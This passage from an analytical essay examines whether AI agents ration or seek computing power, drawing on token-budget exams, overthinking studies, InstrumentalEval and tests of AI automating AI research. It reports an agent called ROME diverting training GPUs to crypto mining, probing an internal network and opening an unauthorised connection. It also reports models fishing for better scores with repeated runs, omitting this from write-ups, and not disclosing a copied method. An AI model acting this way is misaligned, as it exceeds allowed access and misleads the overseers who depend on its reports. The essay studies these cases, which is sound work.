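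A sensible approach is to start with the questions that offer the most points per token. For example, a 10-point question that takes 1,000 tokens offers one point per 100 tokens, and a 15-point question that takes 6,000 offers one per 400, so the 10-point question should come first. The models mostly worked through the exam from top to bottom. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of tokens a model used on a question and three facts about the question, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

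| Tokens spent, compared with the question's | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models spent more tokens on harder questions in short exams, but this tendency was much weaker in long exams, where tokens were scarcer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models were reacting to difficulty rather than planning for it, and that once they started a hard question, they kept going for as long as their remaining tokens allowed.

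Because of this habit, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40 per cent of the questions in the 20-question exams. They and the two larger models also chose their questions badly. In one set of ten-question exams, the questions a model worked on overlapped by 59 per cent with those offering it the most points per token, the same as if it had chosen at random. The models spent about 32 per cent of their tokens on questions that the same model had got wrong when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. An agent following the stopping rule would have spent much less on such questions, although one failure doesn't prove that the model could never answer them.

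The order of the questions had a large effect on the score. When the easier questions were worth more, the two strongest models, both versions of DeepSeek-V4, scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower if the hard questions came first. They could have skipped to the easy questions but mostly didn't. In the 20-question exams, all seven models would have scored higher, by an average of 5 points, with a separate prompt and an equal share of the tokens for each question. Part of that gap may come from the confusion of having 20 questions in one prompt. In the five-question exams, the models did slightly better with the shared token budget.

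Fan and colleagues also told the models to plan how they would divide the budget. In the 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions that the five smaller models worked on from 40 to 54 per cent, but their effort became, if anything, less closely related to the points each question was worth. The same happened with questions about computer code.

The models had an instruction to maximise the score, so a missing instruction can't explain the result. They may be unable to judge in advance how much computation a question will need. They may also have learned, from training on one question at a time, to prioritise the current question over the points listed in the prompt. The exam results don't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one the models were not treating computation as a limited resource. All seven are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may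 do better.

### Knowing when thinking will help

A model that has only one question to answer still has to decide when to stop reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that two models could lose accuracy when they reasoned for too long, and other researchers have found the same in more systems. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested four models with increasing token budgets. More tokens usually helped. But on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the small and now old Llama-3 8B went from a right answer to a wrong one at some point on 25.8 per cent of questions, and a much larger Llama model did so on 23.2 per cent. Some of these reversals are probably luck, since a model that guesses will sometimes be right early and wrong later.

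*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, in which a model keeps its right answer but wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, in which it abandons that answer. If tokens were free, only harmful overthinking would still have negative value. The mistakes in harmful overthinking came mainly from faulty logic and misread images, so a calculator would have prevented few of them.

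*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) argues that agents built on language models violate the classical assumption that an agent can ignore a computation that doesn't help. It also finds that the obvious remedy, thinking longer when unsure, is unreliable, because a model's uncertainty indicates in some situations that more computation will help and in others that it won't. A rule that works for one model and task can therefore fail for another.

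A model may nevertheless contain the information it needs to ration its reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) studied models that are given a description in words and find the matching object in a video with sound. A simple classifier could use a model's internal state, before the model wrote any tokens, to predict how much reasoning would be useful. A controller that set the reasoning budget from this prediction cut token use by 60 per cent and kept about 96 per cent of the quality that the model reached by always reasoning at length. The researchers added the classifier and the controller, though, and the model was not using this information to ration its own reasoning.

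Other researchers have tried to supply the missing judgement. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that models have no inherent estimate of how much computation a task needs. They first train a model to predict this amount and decide whether a problem is worth attempting, then train it to make a series of such decisions under a fixed computation limit. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning and adds an outside controller, which weighs the benefit of further reasoning against the extra computation as the model works.

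The evidence from stronger models is less discouraging. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave agents an extra layer that decides what is worth doing next. The layer improved the results of three frontier models on four benchmarks at all the main budget settings. Agents with the layer used more of their budget than agents without it, and they often kept improving at budgets where the others had levelled off. The agents without the layer therefore left unused some computing power that could have improved their work. This is some evidence against the idea that capable systems already have a strong drive for computing power, since a system with such a drive would presumably start by using the power it had been given.

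### Buying more at a stated price

No published experiment appears to have offered AI agents more computing power or time at a stated price and recorded when they bought it. The gap is surprising, because such a test would be fairly simple to run and would bear directly on the premise.

In the running example, an experimenter could offer an agent an improvement for 200 points, varying the improvement and the number of decisions left. An agent that weighed the benefit against the 200 points would buy in only some of these cases, while one that simply liked having computing power would buy in all of them.

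| Improvement offered for 200 points | Decisions left | Total benefit | Buys if it weighs the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip that adds 16.25 points per decision | 20 | 325 | Yes |
| Chip that adds 16.25 points per decision | 10 | 162.5 | No |
| Room for a third block, worth 2.5 per decision | 100 | 250 | Yes |
| Room for a third block, worth 2.5 per decision | 20 | 50 | No |
| Room for a fourth block, worth nothing | 100 | 0 | No |

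The experimenter would have to mention the offer without recommending it, because otherwise the agent might buy only out of obedience. An agent that never bought anything might not want computing power, or it might be unable to calculate whether a purchase was worthwhile. Asking it afterwards what each improvement was worth would help to distinguish these explanations. Fan and colleagues' exams come close to this design, but their models could only divide up a fixed budget.

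*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) comes closer in another respect. It studies a system that learns from examples in its prompt and can accept a penalty to widen the set of explanations it can consider. For example, a learner that has been fitting straight lines to its data might accept the penalty so that it can fit curves as well. The benefit builds up over all the remaining rounds, as the benefit of a new processor would. The paper contrasts this with work by Hammar and colleagues on when a model should stop refining its answer, in which the best threshold doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. The difference is like that between thinking for longer and buying a better machine. But widening the set of explanations doesn't add computing capacity, and a learner could make good use of a wider set without ever seeking more capacity.

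Agents in ordinary use ask for some things they lack, such as the passwords that Claude Code requests. But they need these to finish their assigned task, and asking doesn't explicitly require them to give anything up, so the requests are weak evidence of whether an agent would sacrifice anything for a faster processor.

### Taking resources without being asked

The InstrumentalEval benchmark tests more directly whether models pursue instrumental goals that nobody gave them. Its 76 tasks fall into six groups, based on tendencies that Omohundro, Bostrom and others predicted. Other language models score each response from 0 to 1, and a response that scores above 0.5 counts as instrumentally convergent. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies the benchmark to checkpoints of OLMo-3, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. This training rewards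 the model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

Comparing checkpoints is a good way to find out where a tendency comes from, because if this kind of training produced a desire for resources, later checkpoints should show more of it than earlier ones. The measure has weaknesses. Two very similar responses that score 0.49 and 0.51 fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and judges may disagree about which side a response belongs on, so the study also measures how often they agree. The overall score also combines several goals, so a model could score high by resisting interruption without ever trying to acquire computing resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* treats the instrumental convergence thesis as conditional, holding that capability and goal-directedness make such behaviour useful only in some circumstances.

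The best-known incident outside a benchmark involves ROME, an agent that developers trained on Alibaba's cloud servers for programming and other multi-step tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' paper about the system, reports that ROME diverted some of the graphics processors provided for its training to mining cryptocurrency. The developers began investigating after the cloud provider's firewall issued alerts. They suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they saw that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code. They found from the logs that the agent had started the actions itself. It had also tried to reach parts of the internal network and had opened an unauthorised connection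 to the outside.

Nobody had asked for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it, so the incident is good evidence that an agent in training can misuse computing resources without being told to. It is much weaker evidence about why this happens. The developers call the events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward. But mining would be an instrumental goal only if the money helped the agent achieve another goal, and the developers don't report that the agent used the money or planned to use it.

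ROME also did not gain computing capacity for its own thinking. The processors were already assigned to its training, and mining diverted them from that work, so it probably harmed the model's abilities if it affected them at all. In ROME's place, Omohundro's chess robot would have sold the coins to pay for a better search. ROME may have been starting a similar plan, or it may have discovered mining while trying out actions, or reproduced something from the code it had learned from. Evidence that it mined more when money would have helped with its task would favour the first explanation.

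The developers then created training examples in which an agent meets a hidden hazard and takes the safe course. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this kind of counteraction. Because of such examples, a finished model's behaviour is poor evidence of what its training would have produced without them. The developers don't report how many episodes involved mining, and one incident at one developer is too little evidence to tell how common the behaviour is among agents.

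Developers of other models test for related faults before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, includes an assessment of cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. An agent that took processors it didn't need would be overreaching. But an agent can overreach in many ways that don't involve processors, such as deleting a file it was only supposed to read, so a general measure of overreach doesn't measure resource acquisition specifically.

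### Whether AI systems can improve AI systems

An agent that recognized the value of a better mind would still need the ability to build one. InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI, measures part of this ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the task, which is to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. The standard for comparison is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. The models tested had not seen the paper about this method and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments.

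OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain over the baseline, and seems to have done even that by copying methods it already knew. The unadjusted figure was 35 per cent, but Sol's method slowed training, and part of the improvement came from outside the task's rules. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they failed to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out. Owen and Bye don't decide whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The repeated runs were nearly useless for finding a better method but fairly useful to a system whose goal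 was a higher score, which may complicate research on how agents use computing power.

Overstated results could also mislead an agent about whether to improve itself. Suppose a successful redesign would be worth 1,000 points to an agent and an attempt would use up 200. If the agent would achieve only 15 per cent of the benefit, or 150 points, it should not try. If it believed its own inflated results and expected to achieve half, it would try and lose 50 points.

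Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better, but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when given the text of the paper. These models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye say, however, that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

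Agents have also fallen short in other tests of whole research projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials from July 2026 in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without help, but the unpublished paper's authors judged the work and rejected both attempts. In November, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five models each tried 25 research challenges, with 12 hours and powerful Nvidia processors to design their own experiments, and all five fell below the target.

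In all of these tests, people told the agents to do research and gave them the processors. The results measure how well the agents do research when told to. The scores were poor, but no score, high or low, would show whether a model wants to improve itself.

### Google's two accounts of its progress

AI research consists of many tasks, and automating some of them may not speed up the whole by much. If programming took a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and AI doubled the speed of programming, development would take only 10% less time. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI can automate it.

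Google DeepMind's October report on Gemini 4 Argon finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though it says AI is taking over some components of the research while people remain involved. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Argon had not reached Google's thresholds for either automating or accelerating machine learning research.

In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that using AI to help build its successors had been a major factor in how good the Gemini 4 models were and how quickly they were released. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), the AI helps design a model's structure, tune its settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

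AI's help can be a major factor in each new model even if the rate of progress stays the same, for example if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the company needs the help to maintain its pace. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after three more releases, so the help may have grown since the October report. The report is better evidence about the rate of progress up to Argon because it is a formal assessment, but Kavukcuoglu's remark is a reason to repeat the assessment.

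Neither account is evidence about what the models want, because Google's staff choose the projects, assign the work and decide how many processors each model gets. They could move a model to more processors even if it had no goals at all.
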